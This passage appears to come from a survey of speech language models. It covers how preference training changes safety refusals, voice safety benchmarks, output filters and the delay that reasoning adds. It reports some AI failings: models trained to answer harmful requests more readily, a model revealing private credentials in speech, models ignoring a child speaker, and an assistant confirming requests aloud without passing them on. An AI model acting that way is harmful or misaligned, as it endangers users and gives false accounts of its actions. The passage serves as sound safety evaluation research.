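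Pairs in which Moshi had failed to answer produced most of the gain. Part of that gain may have little to do with safety, because XSTest rewards compliance with harmless requests, and a silent model doesn't comply. But ordinary DPO, without the division by length, raised the safety average to 75.4 while Moshi talked only slightly more, so talking more probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Mistral Large 2 wrote the missing answers, and some of them may have been refusals that Moshi could learn from. Separate scores for safe and unsafe prompts would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

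The improvement also varied by subject. Moshi's ALERT score rose by 24% for kidnapping and 17% for suicide, but fell by 1% for drugs, where it was already low. The version of Moshi with a different voice gained 11 points on the safety average, although its speech matched its text less closely after training.

This test uses transcripts of the speech, so it can detect a refusal that Moshi writes but doesn't say, though it can't detect tone. The instructions for writing preferred replies specified a style that was "a bit funny and cheerful", with no exception for refusals. WildGuard would give the same label to a cheerful refusal and a gentle one, even if the user was in distress.

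### Why DPO weakened refusals in *WavAlign*

Chen and colleagues also applied preference training to text tokens, but their model became less likely to refuse. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused on AdvBench, the safety part of VoiceBench.

| Training | VITA-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Supervised training | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| DPO on all tokens | 65.0 | 88.5 |
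| DPO on text tokens | 71.3 | – |
| GRPO on all tokens | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| GRPO on text tokens | 96.3 | – |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 98.8 | – |
| *WavAlign*'s mixed loss | 97.1 | 99.5 |

Applying DPO only to text tokens prevented the collapse in VITA-Audio's voice, but refusals still fell by 23 points, compared with 29 when DPO also trained the speech tokens. Most of the fall therefore didn't depend on training the speech tokens.

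The preference data may have favored answering harmful requests over refusing them. The printed criteria for judging content cover accuracy, completeness, structure and whether the answer evades the question, but not safety. Suppose a refusal scores 2 for content and a helpful answer to the same harmful request scores 5, while both score 4 for voice. Their averages are 3.0 and 4.5, and the 1.5 gap exceeds the 0.5 needed for a pair, so DPO would train the model to prefer the helpful answer. This example shows only what the criteria allow, because a safety-trained judge might still mark the harmful answer down.

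The two training sets with safety in their names supply only 74 of the 13,510 samples, or about 0.5%, so probably few pairs compared answers to harmful requests directly. A more likely cause is that thousands of ordinary pairs taught the model to answer directly and fully, and it then did the same with requests it should have declined.

But the criteria can't be the only cause. The printed reward prompt for overall answer quality also favours answers that fulfil the purpose of the question and doesn't mention safety, yet refusals rose slightly under GRPO. GRPO changed the model less overall, and its comparisons may also have contained fewer harmful answers. If VITA-Audio refused each harmful request 94.1% of the time, independently, a group of four samples would include a non-refusal 22% of the time, and a group of eight 39% of the time. DPO then uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of the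 eight, so a single harmful answer becomes the preferred one if it scores highest.

Some of the fall may also come from how the benchmark counts refusals. *VoiceBench* (2024) counts a reply as a refusal if the model's text contains a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". DPO on text tokens made VITA-Audio's replies more empathetic, and a refusal that begins "I'm worried about what you're planning" might contain none of those phrases. Garbled text would also count as a failure to refuse, while a reply that apologises but gives the instructions anyway could count as a refusal. The same rule may have raised the refusal score after supervised training if the example answers used stock phrases.

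The two studies used different models and tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, they suggest that limiting the loss to text tokens doesn't determine whether refusals become more or less common. The choice of preferred answers probably matters more.

### What text scores miss

*VoiceBench* scores text because some of the assistants it covers can't speak. A score of 97.1 for *WavAlign*'s mixed loss therefore shows that the model wrote refusals, but not whether users would hear them. After DPO on all tokens, VITA-Audio still refused 65% of the harmful requests in writing, but its voice had deteriorated so much that some of these refusals may have been hard to follow.

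Newer benchmarks label replies more carefully. *RedVox* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to judge separately whether each reply is relevant to the request, whether it is safe and whether it is a refusal. This distinguishes irrelevant replies from both refusals and harmful answers, which a search for set phrases can't do. When the request is spoken, the judge receives a transcript.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of speech models with matched typed and spoken requests, using a text model as the judge. Without attempts to trick them, the models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of spoken requests, compared with 82.5% of those typed in English. But it revealed private credentials, such as account numbers, in 78% of cases with clear speech, compared with 24% of typed cases. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models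 for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 gave slightly more toxic replies to audio, while Qwen2 gave slightly more toxic replies to text.

Partial compliance makes the scores harder to interpret. For openly harmful requests, *VoxSafeBench* counts a reply as a refusal only if it gives no harmful details. For requests that become risky because of how or where someone speaks, it has separate labels for ignoring the risk, warning but answering anyway, and declining. Its safety awareness rate combines the last two, so a model can score well even if it answers risky requests after a warning.

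In one of these tasks, a child asks how to use a power drill. The words are harmless, but a good reply would tell the child to get an adult's help. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in this task directly, without acknowledging that the speaker was a child. Gemini 3 Pro did the same 59.5% of the time. When Wang and colleagues told text models that the speaker was a child, the best model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. Leading speech models could usually identify such cues when asked about them, so they often failed because they didn't act on the cues.

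Safety also involves giving advice, which refusal tests don't measure. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial assistants the same story from a distressed user who had hit their head when someone pushed them down the stairs. In the text apps, every assistant told the user to seek medical care in all 30 trials. In the voice apps, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times.

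Lee and colleagues argue that shorter replies can't fully explain this, because GPT's typical reply was about as long in voice as in text. But GPT's voice replies without the advice had a median length of 26 words, compared with 140 for those with it, so length may explain much of GPT's drop. The Gemini results support their argument better. When they sent Gemini the recordings through its API, all 30 replies included the advice, though none was longer than 54 words. But that test used a different Gemini model from the one in the voice app, and the whole study uses one story. The coding was also sometimes generous. In one printed example, Claude's remark that the injuries "sound concerning" was counted as telling the user to get care.

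Judging the recording itself could reveal more than judging a transcript. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested audio models as safety judges on 24,000 synthetic conversations, each with one unsafe turn. The judges received the recording, a transcript or both. The sound provided evidence that the words didn't, but adding it to a transcript sometimes made judgments worse. Synthetic speech also introduced a small bias, as resynthesising safe turns raised the safety scores by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

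These conversations test whether a judge can recognise unsafe speech, but not whether an assistant's refusal sounds like a refusal. Researchers could test that by voicing the same refusal firmly, hesitantly and playfully, then asking listeners whether the assistant seemed willing to help if pressed.

### Checking the text before the voice says it

Developers can also add a filter that blocks harmful replies the model fails to refuse. How well this works depends on how much text exists before the user hears anything.

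In a cascade or thinker-talker model, the filter can check the whole reply before the speech decoder starts and replace a harmful answer with a refusal. The user then has to wait for the full text. Checking one sentence at a time is faster but riskier. An answer to the burglar might open with "That depends on the kind of house", which looks harmless without the next sentence.

An interleaved model starts speaking before its text is complete, but it can generate text well ahead of the speech. Step-Audio-AQAA writes about three seconds' worth of text for each third of a second of speech it generates. By the time it has written the text of a 12-second reply, it has generated only about one second of audio. A filter could therefore stop most of a harmful answer, though the user might hear the beginning. Replacing the answer is harder than in a thinker-talker model because the old text and speech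 tokens are still in the context. The system would have to remove them before the model continued. Otherwise, the rest of the reply might follow from the blocked answer.

In conversation, a filter has almost no time to check Moshi's text before the user hears it, because Moshi produces each text token in the same 80-millisecond step as the matching audio. In the burglary example, the user would hear Moshi offer tips before the filter could read what the tips were about. The system could then cut the sound. It could also delay all audio by two seconds to give the filter time, but Moshi would lose the quick responses that are its main advantage over a cascade.

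A textless model has no text to check, so the system has to transcribe the generated audio and filter the transcript before playing the sound. This adds delay, and the filter can miss a harmful word that the recogniser gets wrong. The same check would be useful in the other designs, because a filter that reads only the model's text can't detect a refusal that the voice mispronounces.

None of these text filters would catch the problem with the power drill, because both the question and the instructions are acceptable for an adult. A filter would need a separate signal that the speaker is a child.

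## The delay from thinking before speaking, and how training shortens it

Language models answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. In a text chat, the user can watch that reasoning appear or skip it. A voice assistant usually reasons in silence, and a few seconds of silence on a phone call can sound like a lost connection.

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* compares a thinker-talker model trained with and without this reasoning. On spoken maths questions with several steps, reasoning raised accuracy from 63.0% to 85.6% but added 12.82 seconds of silence before the reply.

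### The parts of the delay

Time to first audio runs from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the reply. It has five parts:

$$T = T_{\text{end}} + T_{\text{in}} + \frac{N}{v} + T_{\text{word}} + T_{\text{sound}}$$

$T_{\text{end}}$ is the time the system takes to decide that the user has finished, and $T_{\text{in}}$ is the time it takes to process the last of the input. $N$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $v$ is how many tokens the model generates per second. $T_{\text{word}}$ is the time to the first text of the answer, and $T_{\text{sound}}$ is the time the speech decoder takes to turn that text into audio.

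The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives enough detail to fill in most of these. The table adds the X-Talk cascade's 500-millisecond wait for the end of a turn. The last column shows the delay that 300 reasoning tokens would add at the thinker's speed of 75 tokens a second.

| Part | Without reasoning | With 300 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the user has finished | 500 ms | 500 ms |
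| Processing the last of the input | 72 ms | 72 ms |
| Reasoning | 0 ms | 4,000 ms |
| First text token | 88 ms | 88 ms |
| First sound | 74 ms | 74 ms |
| Total | 734 ms | 4,734 ms |

When a model reasons before speaking, the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the delay. At 40 tokens a second, the speed used in the maths experiment, 300 tokens of reasoning would take 7.5 seconds. The 12.82 seconds of silence correspond to about 513 tokens.

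Published figures are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the delay. The Qwen team's headline figure of 234 milliseconds excludes the wait for the end of the turn and is a theoretical value for one user with no earlier conversation. With six simultaneous users, it rises to 1,172 milliseconds and the thinker slows to 53 tokens a second, so 300 reasoning tokens would take 5.7 seconds. The 12.82-second figure counts only the silence while the model reasons.

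### How the delay differs between designs

In a cascade or a thinker-talker model, the text module reasons at its normal writing speed. The speech decoder has to wait for the reasoning to end, because the text to be spoken comes after it. An interleaved model also has to finish reasoning, and then it writes a run of text before its first speech token. In GLM-4-Voice, that run is 13 text tokens, which would add about a third of a second at 40 tokens a second.

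A parallel model like Moshi is much slower at reasoning before it speaks. It writes one text token in each 80-millisecond frame, or 12.5 a second, so 100 reasoning tokens take 8 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds at 40 tokens a second. Faster hardware doesn't help, because each step also takes in the next 80 milliseconds of the user's audio, which can't arrive early. But a parallel model can make up for this by reasoning before the question ends, since its text stream is mostly padding while the user talks.

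Qwen3-Omni has a Thinking variant, trained to reason before it answers. On VoiceBench's spoken questions, it scored 88.8 overall, compared with 85.5 for the standard version. Most of the gain came from knowledge and reasoning, where the MMSU score rose from 68.1 to 83.0. Refusals of harmful requests fell slightly, from 99.3 to 97.2. These scores are for written answers, so they don't show that the Thinking variant can speak. The 234-millisecond figure also doesn't apply to a model that reasons first, because it includes no reasoning time.

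### Reasoning settings in current products

Some commercial voice models let developers choose how much the model reasons. GPT-Realtime-2 has five levels, from "minimal" to "xhigh". According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), the default is "low", which keeps simple exchanges fast. OpenAI's documentation page *gpt-realtime-2* adds that more reasoning can increase the delay and the number of output tokens.

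*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to produce audio at minimal effort and scored 71.8% on BigBench-Audio. At high effort, it took 2.33 seconds and scored 96.6%. That is a large gain for 1.2 extra seconds, in which a model writing 40 tokens a second would produce only 48 tokens. GPT-Realtime-2 probably either writes much faster or begins some replies before it finishes reasoning. OpenAI has since released GPT-Realtime-2.1, which TecnoAndroid's *GPT-Live-1 nelle API* (2026) mentions without giving its delay.

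Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* reports an initial delay of 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live, down from over a second in the previous generation. Developers can adjust the model's thinking level. Google reports a score of 79.6% on Tau Voice v2, a test of voice agents, with thinking set to high, but doesn't say which level it used to measure the 0.39-second delay, so the two figures may come from different settings.

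Time to first audio can also be short when the answer itself takes much longer. For requests that need several steps with other software, Gemini 4 Live acknowledges the user at once and does the work in parallel. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 keeps talking while a second model handles deeper reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that some developers found GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without passing it on. The caller then hears a quick reply but never gets the result.

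HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* explains that ChatGPT's earlier voice mode treated silence as the end of a turn, so it could interrupt someone who had paused to think. GPT-Live-1 decides many times a second whether to speak or keep listening, so it doesn't need a fixed wait.

### Teaching Moshi to reason in its text stream

In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, Shih, Raj and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Moshi to reason and then tried to reduce the delay this caused. Their work is the most detailed study of how training affects that delay.

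The researchers started with written questions that came with reasoning and answers. They kept about 690,000 examples with questions of 60 words or fewer and used a language model to rewrite them in a spoken style. They then synthesised the questions and answers as speech and left the reasoning as text.

In the training examples, Moshi's text stream first holds a transcript of the user's words, which runs 480 milliseconds behind the speech. The reasoning follows, between opening and closing markers, and then the text of the spoken answer. While Moshi reasons, its speech tokens decode to silence. The team trained the whole model on these examples with ordinary supervised learning.

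They tested it on spoken versions of six sets of written questions. Four of the sets include the possible answers in each question, as in "Is it soil, minerals, food, or water?" A language model judged transcripts of the spoken answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Original Moshi | With reasoning | With reasoning but no transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science, with options) | 30.2 | 77.7 | 55.8 |
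| ARC-Challenge (harder science, with options) | 21.5 | 59.8 | 44.0 |
| SIQA (social situations, with options) | 22.8 | 56.1 | 50.1 |
| PIQA (practical tasks, with options) | 23.8 | 56.9 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 8.7 | 16.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama Questions (short factual questions) | 42.8 | 57.8 | 59.9 |

Accuracy on the five reasoning tests rose to an average of 2.4 times its original level. Much of that gain depends on the transcript. The ARC-Easy score drops by 22 points without it, so part of the apparent improvement in reasoning is better understanding of the question. About five in six maths answers were still wrong.

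The gain on factual questions is less certain. Wu and colleagues at Kyutai measured 60.3% for Moshi on Llama Questions before any preference training, which is higher than the trained model's score here. Scores on this test evidently depend a lot on how researchers run it.

Shih and colleagues also compared reasoning in text with reasoning aloud, training separate versions of Moshi only on GSM8K. The version that reasoned in text scored 17.5%, and the one that reasoned aloud scored 17.2%. A version trained on the same questions and answers without reasoning scored 3.5%, well below the original Moshi, so training on the questions and answers alone can't explain the improvement.

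Text and spoken reasoning were equally accurate, but the text sequences averaged 119 tokens and the spoken ones 369. The paper's introduction describes text as twice as efficient, but these figures make it about three times as efficient. At 12.5 tokens a second, text reasoning takes 9.5 seconds of silence and spoken reasoning takes almost 30 seconds of talking. Spoken reasoning doesn't delay the first audio, but the user has to listen to all of it before hearing the answer.

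### Starting before the question ends

Some questions contain everything needed for an answer before they end. Moshi could start reasoning after "France" in "What is the capital of France, is it New York or Paris?", but it needs the last word of "What is the capital of France?". Always starting to reason a fixed number of words before the end would therefore work for the first question and fail for the second.

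Shih and colleagues devised a measure called question completeness to find the right moment in each training example. For a question of $N$ words, the completeness after word $p$ is

$$\zeta(p) = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(X_N \,\|\, X_p)}{D_{\text{KL}}(X_N \,\|\, X_0)}$$

$X_p$ is the probability that a separate language model, Llama 3 8B, assigns to the reasoning and answer given only the first $p$ words of the question. $X_N$ is that probability given the whole question, and $X_0$ is that probability given none of it. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the same divergence as in the GRPO formula, measures how much the predictions based on part of the question differ from those based on all of it.

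Completeness is therefore 0 before the question starts and 1 at the end. If the divergence is 40 with no question and 2 after the word "France", completeness at that word is $1 - 2/40 = 0.95$.

The reasoning starts at the first word where completeness reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$\hat{p} = \min\{p : \zeta(p) \ge \theta\}$$

The team set $\theta$ at 0.95 after checking examples by hand, because this matched their own sense of when a question was complete. They considered using the largest jump in completeness instead, but an important word early in a question can cause a big jump before the question can be answered.

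Calculating $\zeta$ requires the full question and its answer, so Moshi can't do it during a conversation. Instead, the team used $\zeta$ to move the reasoning earlier in the training examples, and Moshi learned from these when to start reasoning. Two more markers let the text stream switch between the transcript and the reasoning, so Moshi can keep transcribing the user's words while it works on the answer.

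Lowering $\theta$ in steps from 0.95 to 0.65 shortened the delay on every test, but starting the reasoning earlier also reduced accuracy. Using question completeness still gave a better trade-off between delay and accuracy than starting the reasoning a fixed number of words earlier. At the same delay, it was four points more accurate on ARC-Easy. Training with a larger fixed shift didn't reliably shorten the delay on PIQA and GSM8K.

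Moshi can give a wrong answer when it starts reasoning too soon. In one example, the question was what a friend who had just finished college would want to do next, and one of the options was to get a job. Moshi began reasoning before that option came up, its reasoning turned to rivers flowing through valleys, and it gave that as its answer.

*SHANKS* (2025) handles timing more simply. It splits the user's speech into chunks, and the model reasons about each chunk while the user speaks the next. The method also works with cascades. *SHANKS* reports that the model successfully completed 56.9% of its calls to other software before the user stopped talking. A travel assistant, for example, could look up a booking while the caller was still explaining the problem.

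*A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) points out two limits to any such method. A short question may need long reasoning, and a model that starts early works with incomplete information. The first limit is severe for Moshi. The questions in Llama Questions last three seconds on average, or about 37 text slots, some of which the transcript uses. The maths questions last about 15 seconds, but the part that defines the calculation often comes at the end.

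### Preference pairs for shorter reasoning

After supervised training, Moshi still often failed to update its reasoning when the user said something new, and it reasoned at length about easy questions. For example, when asked which of a moon, a cell, a light ray and a molecule is best seen through a telescope, it explained how telescopes work and then considered every option.

Shih and colleagues used DPO to correct both faults. They had the trained model answer each question several times, forcing it to start reasoning when completeness reached $\theta$. For the first fault, they preferred answers that were correct when spoken. For the second, they also considered the length of the reasoning, favoring short, correct answers.

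The loss follows Wu and colleagues' length-normalised, text-only loss for Moshi, but it also leaves out the transcript of the user's words, which is no guide to which answer is better. The team then added a small supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ again stands for the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The extra term keeps the preferred answer's absolute probability high, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee.

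The team measured delay as the number of tokens between the end of the question and the start of the reply. The next table gives these delays in seconds, at 80 milliseconds per token. Both early-reasoning versions use a threshold of 0.75. The preference training is the kind that favours correct and shorter reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy, full question first | Accuracy, early reasoning | Accuracy, early with DPO | Delay, early reasoning | Delay, early with DPO |
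|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 62.8% | 65.4% | 3.9 s | 1.0 s |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.8% | 43.2% | 46.0% | 4.0 s | 1.1 s |
| SIQA | 56.1% | 45.1% | 45.3% | 4.0 s | 1.0 s |
| PIQA | 56.9% | 40.7% | 46.0% | 3.7 s | 1.5 s |
| GSM8K | 16.1% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 6.1 s | 3.9 s |
| Llama Questions | 57.8% | 56.2% | 56.9% | 2.8 s | 1.7 s |

DPO shortened the starting model's delay on every test and raised its accuracy a little, but the paper's claim of 70% less delay without lost accuracy needs two qualifications.

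The 70% figure fits only the four tests with spoken answer options, where the average delay fell by 71%. It fell by 41% on Llama Questions, 36% on GSM8K and 59% across all six tests. People rarely read out possible answers when they ask a question, so the smaller reductions may be a better guide to ordinary use.

Accuracy also held up only in comparison with a model that had already lost a lot of it by starting to reason early. The final model scores 11 to 14 points lower on the four multiple-choice tests than the version that reasons after the full question. It is still about twice as accurate as the original Moshi on the reasoning tests, so a developer may well accept the lower accuracy in exchange for a shorter delay.

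The telescope question suggests why reasoning about multiple-choice options is so easy to shorten. After DPO, Moshi began its reasoning just after the first option and stated that the correct answer was A before giving the reason, which was that you can see the moon through a telescope. This order works if the model can produce the answer without working through intermediate steps. A maths problem requires intermediate results, so less of the reasoning can be cut.

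In practice, the delays would be somewhat longer than the table shows. If Moshi hadn't begun reasoning by the end of the question, the team's software inserted the opening marker. A deployed system would first have to detect that the user had finished.

### How a preference about reasoning changes the timing

Training Moshi to prefer shorter reasoning also makes it speak sooner, because each reasoning token takes up a time slot of fixed length. DPO removed about 30 tokens on average, so the reply started 2.4 seconds earlier. Removing 30 tokens from Qwen3-Omni's thinker would save only 0.4 seconds.

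Preference training changed Moshi's timing even when the pairs rewarded only correct answers. After supervised training with a threshold of 0.75, Moshi began reasoning about 0.46 seconds before the intended point on average. Training on correctness reduced this to 0.12 seconds. Accuracy improved on every test and the delay grew slightly, because Moshi now started reasoning later in the question. On the question about the college friend, it still began reasoning at the same early point, but it took the later options into account and answered correctly.

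Training a parallel model to be more accurate could therefore unintentionally make it slower to reply, while rewarding quick replies could teach it to stop listening too soon. Shih and colleagues limited the second risk by considering both correctness and length when they chose preference pairs. However, they tested only single questions that ended as planned and did not test callers who change their minds mid-sentence.

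## Thinking while speaking

A voice model can also reason during its own reply. Speech takes longer to play than to generate, so the model can reason silently about what to say next while the user listens to what it has already generated. This lets the reply start before the chain of thought is complete, at the risk that the user hears the first words of an answer the model is still working out.

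### Fitting reasoning into two seconds of speech

*STITCH* applies this idea to GLM-4-Voice, the interleaved model that alternates 13 text tokens with 26 speech tokens. It adds a run of 100 unspoken text tokens to each cycle for reasoning.

The speech tokens in one cycle last about two seconds. On an A100, a common data-centre chip, the model generates about 80 tokens a second, or 160 while that speech plays. The next cycle needs 39 of them for its own text and speech, which leaves room for

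$$80 \times 2 - (13 + 26) = 121$$

reasoning tokens. With 100, the whole cycle takes 139 tokens, or 1.74 seconds, so the next speech is ready about a quarter of a second before the current speech runs out.

The margin is smaller at the start of the reply because the first 26 speech tokens last only about 1.6 seconds. At 86 tokens a second, the speed the paper uses in its more detailed calculation, that leaves room for about 99 reasoning tokens. The faster H100 chip leaves room for about 158.

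A busy server may generate tokens more slowly. At 60 tokens a second, it would have time for only 81 reasoning tokens during two seconds of speech. The developer can shorten each run of reasoning without retraining by inserting the marker that ends it. With 80 tokens in each run, accuracy on maths was still about 90% of its level with 100.

*STITCH* has two versions, one that starts with reasoning and one that starts with speech. The next table compares them with a model that finishes reasoning before it speaks and a model trained on the same answers without reasoning. The times cover token generation up to the first stretch of speech, at 80 tokens a second, but not the other parts of the delay described in the previous section.

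| Version | Tokens before first speech | Time | Accuracy on GSM8K | Average on five maths sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 39 | 0.5 s | 35.7% | 63.0% |
| Speaks first | 39 | 0.5 s | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| Reasons first | 139 | 1.7 s | 58.7% | 78.7% |
| Finishes reasoning, then speaks | 399 on GSM8K | 5.0 s | 64.9% | 79.1% |

The version that speaks first gains 15 points on average with no added delay. Better training data can't explain all of the benefit of reasoning, because a single model trained to answer with or without full reasoning averaged 77.5% with it and 67.4% without.

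The average understates how much speaking early lowers scores on hard questions. It weights all five sets equally, although one has 109 questions and GSM8K has 1,310. On GSM8K, the hardest set, the model scores eight points lower when it speaks first than when it finishes reasoning before it speaks.

These scores also come from the model's text. In transcripts of its speech, the version that speaks first averaged 71.7% and the version without reasoning averaged 58.0%. The gain users would hear is therefore slightly smaller, at 13.7 points.

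All the training was supervised. It updated the whole language model on about 400,000 examples and left the speech encoder and decoder frozen. For the version that finishes reasoning first, the team also tried training only small added matrices. That model learned the format but made trivial mistakes, and its GSM8K accuracy stayed at about 35%.

In another experiment relevant to the output-mode gap, the team hid the spoken text and speech tokens from the reasoning tokens, so that the reasoning could continue as if uninterrupted. Accuracy on maths was similar, so the interruptions themselves seem to do little harm to the reasoning, at least in a model trained to alternate between reasoning and speaking.

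### Single tokens, two models and reinforcement learning

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) alternates between answering and reasoning in much smaller steps. Its thinker generates two tokens of the spoken answer and then eight of reasoning, and only the answer tokens go to the talker. At about 100 tokens a second, the thinker generates 20 answer tokens a second. English speech needs only three or four, so the text is generated much faster than it is spoken.

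The team built a set of three million spoken maths problems for this. The thinker first learned to reason before answering, then to alternate between reasoning and answering in text, and then to do the same with spoken questions. The team froze the thinker before training the talker, so learning to speak couldn't change the reasoning.

The model scored 68.6% on Spoken-MQA, the set of spoken maths questions used earlier, compared with 63.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, its starting model. The abstract reports relative gains of 19.1% in arithmetic and 6.4% on word problems, which are 12.4 and 4.1 percentage points. The paper describes the delay as zero because the answer tokens come first. It doesn't test a model trained on the same problems without alternation, so the gain may come partly from the extra maths training.

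Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind-Paced Speaking*, run two copies of StepFun's Step-Audio 2 with the same weights, so that reasoning and speech don't have to alternate. One copy reasons continuously while the other speaks. After every 80 reasoning tokens, the speaking copy receives the new reasoning and produces another 100 tokens, 20 of text and 80 of speech. StepFun uses the method in its released model Step-Audio R1.1.

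The speaking copy has to work with unfinished reasoning, so the team trained the model on examples with part of the reasoning removed. The target answer stayed the same however much was missing. This supervised training keeps the speech fluent by teaching the model to give a full answer from partial reasoning, but it doesn't teach the model to hold back a conclusion.

| Version of *Mind-Paced Speaking* | Extra tokens before the answer | Arithmetic | Word problems | Spoken-MQA overall |
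|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | 47.6% | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| Speaks first | 0 | 77.3% | 94.9% | 92.8% |
| Reasons first, for 80 tokens | 80 | 86.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| Finishes reasoning, then speaks | 762 | 89.0% | 93.6% | 93.0% |

At 80 tokens a second, 762 tokens would take 9.5 seconds and 80 would take one second. Wu and colleagues at StepFun argue that two models work better than one that has to keep switching between thinking and talking. They cite the 68.6% that Mini-Omni-Reasoner, a single model, scored on the same test. But the difference in scores mostly reflects the models they started from. The original Step-Audio 2 already scored 88.8%, and their method added 4.0 points when it spoke first, while Mini-Omni-Reasoner added 4.9 points to a much weaker model.

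Only one of these methods, from *Thinking-while-speaking* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning. It divides the answer by meaning instead of by a fixed number of tokens, and each stretch of reasoning leads to one short sentence that a person might say in a breath. The team trained the thinker of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on about 12,000 logic and maths examples, first by supervised training and then with GRPO.

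GRPO's reward has three parts. One scores the length of each stretch of reasoning, so that it fits within the speech that plays meanwhile:

$$r_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \left(\frac{L_i - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}/2}\right)^2\right)$$

$L_i$ is the number of words in stretch $i$, and $L_{\text{target}}$ is the intended number. With a target of 40 words, for example, a stretch of 40 scores 1, a stretch of 30 or 50 scores 0.75, and a stretch of 20 or 60 scores 0. An answer's score for this part is the average over its stretches, or 0 if the answer breaks the alternating format.

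Another part rewards a correct final answer. The third rewards fluency, measured by the probability a frozen language model assigns to the joined spoken sentences. Only correct answers receive this fluency reward, which stops the model from sacrificing accuracy for smooth phrasing.

On maths tests, the length reward cut the reasoning from 129 tokens to 105 and left accuracy at about 69%. Across four logic and maths tests, the finished model averaged 49.3%, against 47.2% after supervised training alone and 51.1% for a version that finishes reasoning before it speaks. Most of the benefit therefore came before reinforcement learning.

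Du and colleagues also report a gain of 13% over a model trained to speak a brief chain of thought, which averaged 36.9%. That model is a weak comparison on Spoken-MQA, where training lowered its score from 69.4% to 53.2%, while the new method scored 74.4%. The paper reports whether a model can respond instantly but gives no response times. The new method's answers begin with reasoning, so there must be some wait.

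The four methods put the training in different places.

| Method | How reasoning and speech share the time | What training changes | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STITCH* | Runs of 100 reasoning tokens between runs of text and speech | The shared language model | Supervised |
| Xie and colleagues | Eight reasoning tokens after every two answer tokens | The thinker, then the talker | Supervised |
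| Wu and colleagues at StepFun | One copy reasons while the other speaks | The weights both copies use | Supervised, with incomplete reasoning |
| Du and colleagues | A stretch of reasoning before each spoken sentence | The thinker | Supervised, then GRPO |

### Rewriting the reasoning or reporting progress

A developer can leave the reasoning model unchanged and add a second model that turns its reasoning into text to be spoken, instead of training one model to do both. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this in a cascade. A language model writes its reasoning, and a smaller model called ReVerT reads it line by line. After each line, ReVerT either waits for the next or writes a short, speakable sentence for a speech synthesiser. Only ReVerT is trained, on reasoning with spoken summaries inserted at the right points.

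With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the reasoning model, ReVerT scored 92.7% on GSM8K, the same as the written reasoning, and cut the average answer from 154 words to 44. Training the reasoning model itself to give short spoken answers lowered accuracy to 68.7%. This strongly supports keeping reasoning and speaking separate, although the retrained model also could not write out its working.

ReVerT started writing its first sentence after 2.72 seconds, compared with 8.08 seconds for a version that finished reasoning first. Writing the sentence took about another 0.45 seconds in both cases. Woo and colleagues suggest filling the remaining wait with a phrase such as "Let me think".

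*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, from September 2026, develops that idea. A model with half a billion parameters makes one-sentence remarks while the thinker reasons. The first comes immediately and acknowledges the particular question. Later ones report progress when the thinker reaches a preliminary conclusion. If a remark ends while the thinker is still working, the system requests another, based on the latest finished paragraph of reasoning. When the reasoning ends, the system cancels any remarks it hasn't yet synthesised.

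Speaking while reasoning separates unmasked silence, the time when the model is reasoning and the user hears nothing, from the wait for the answer. In a model that reasons silently, these two delays are the same. The paper reports very low unmasked silence for most test questions and accuracy comparable to that of a model that finishes reasoning before it speaks. But the remarks don't make the reasoning faster, and the system finishes the current remark before it generates the answer. If the reasoning ends one second into a four-second remark, the answer comes three seconds later than it could have.

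### Committing to an answer too early

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. A model that speaks before it reasons might begin "Yes, you can take" and only then identify the risk of bleeding. It can correct itself, but the user has already heard "yes" and may have stopped listening.

The average lengths in *STITCH* suggest how much of an answer the model produces before it finishes reasoning. On GSM8K, the version that speaks first uses about 335 reasoning tokens in four runs and 62 text tokens in five, so four of the five runs of text come before the reasoning ends. In the version that reasons first, about three of the six do.

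Speaking early usually does little damage on these questions because the model's first run of text tends to restate the problem, as in "Claire makes a 3-egg omelette every morning". Yes-or-no questions and bare sums give it less room to do that.

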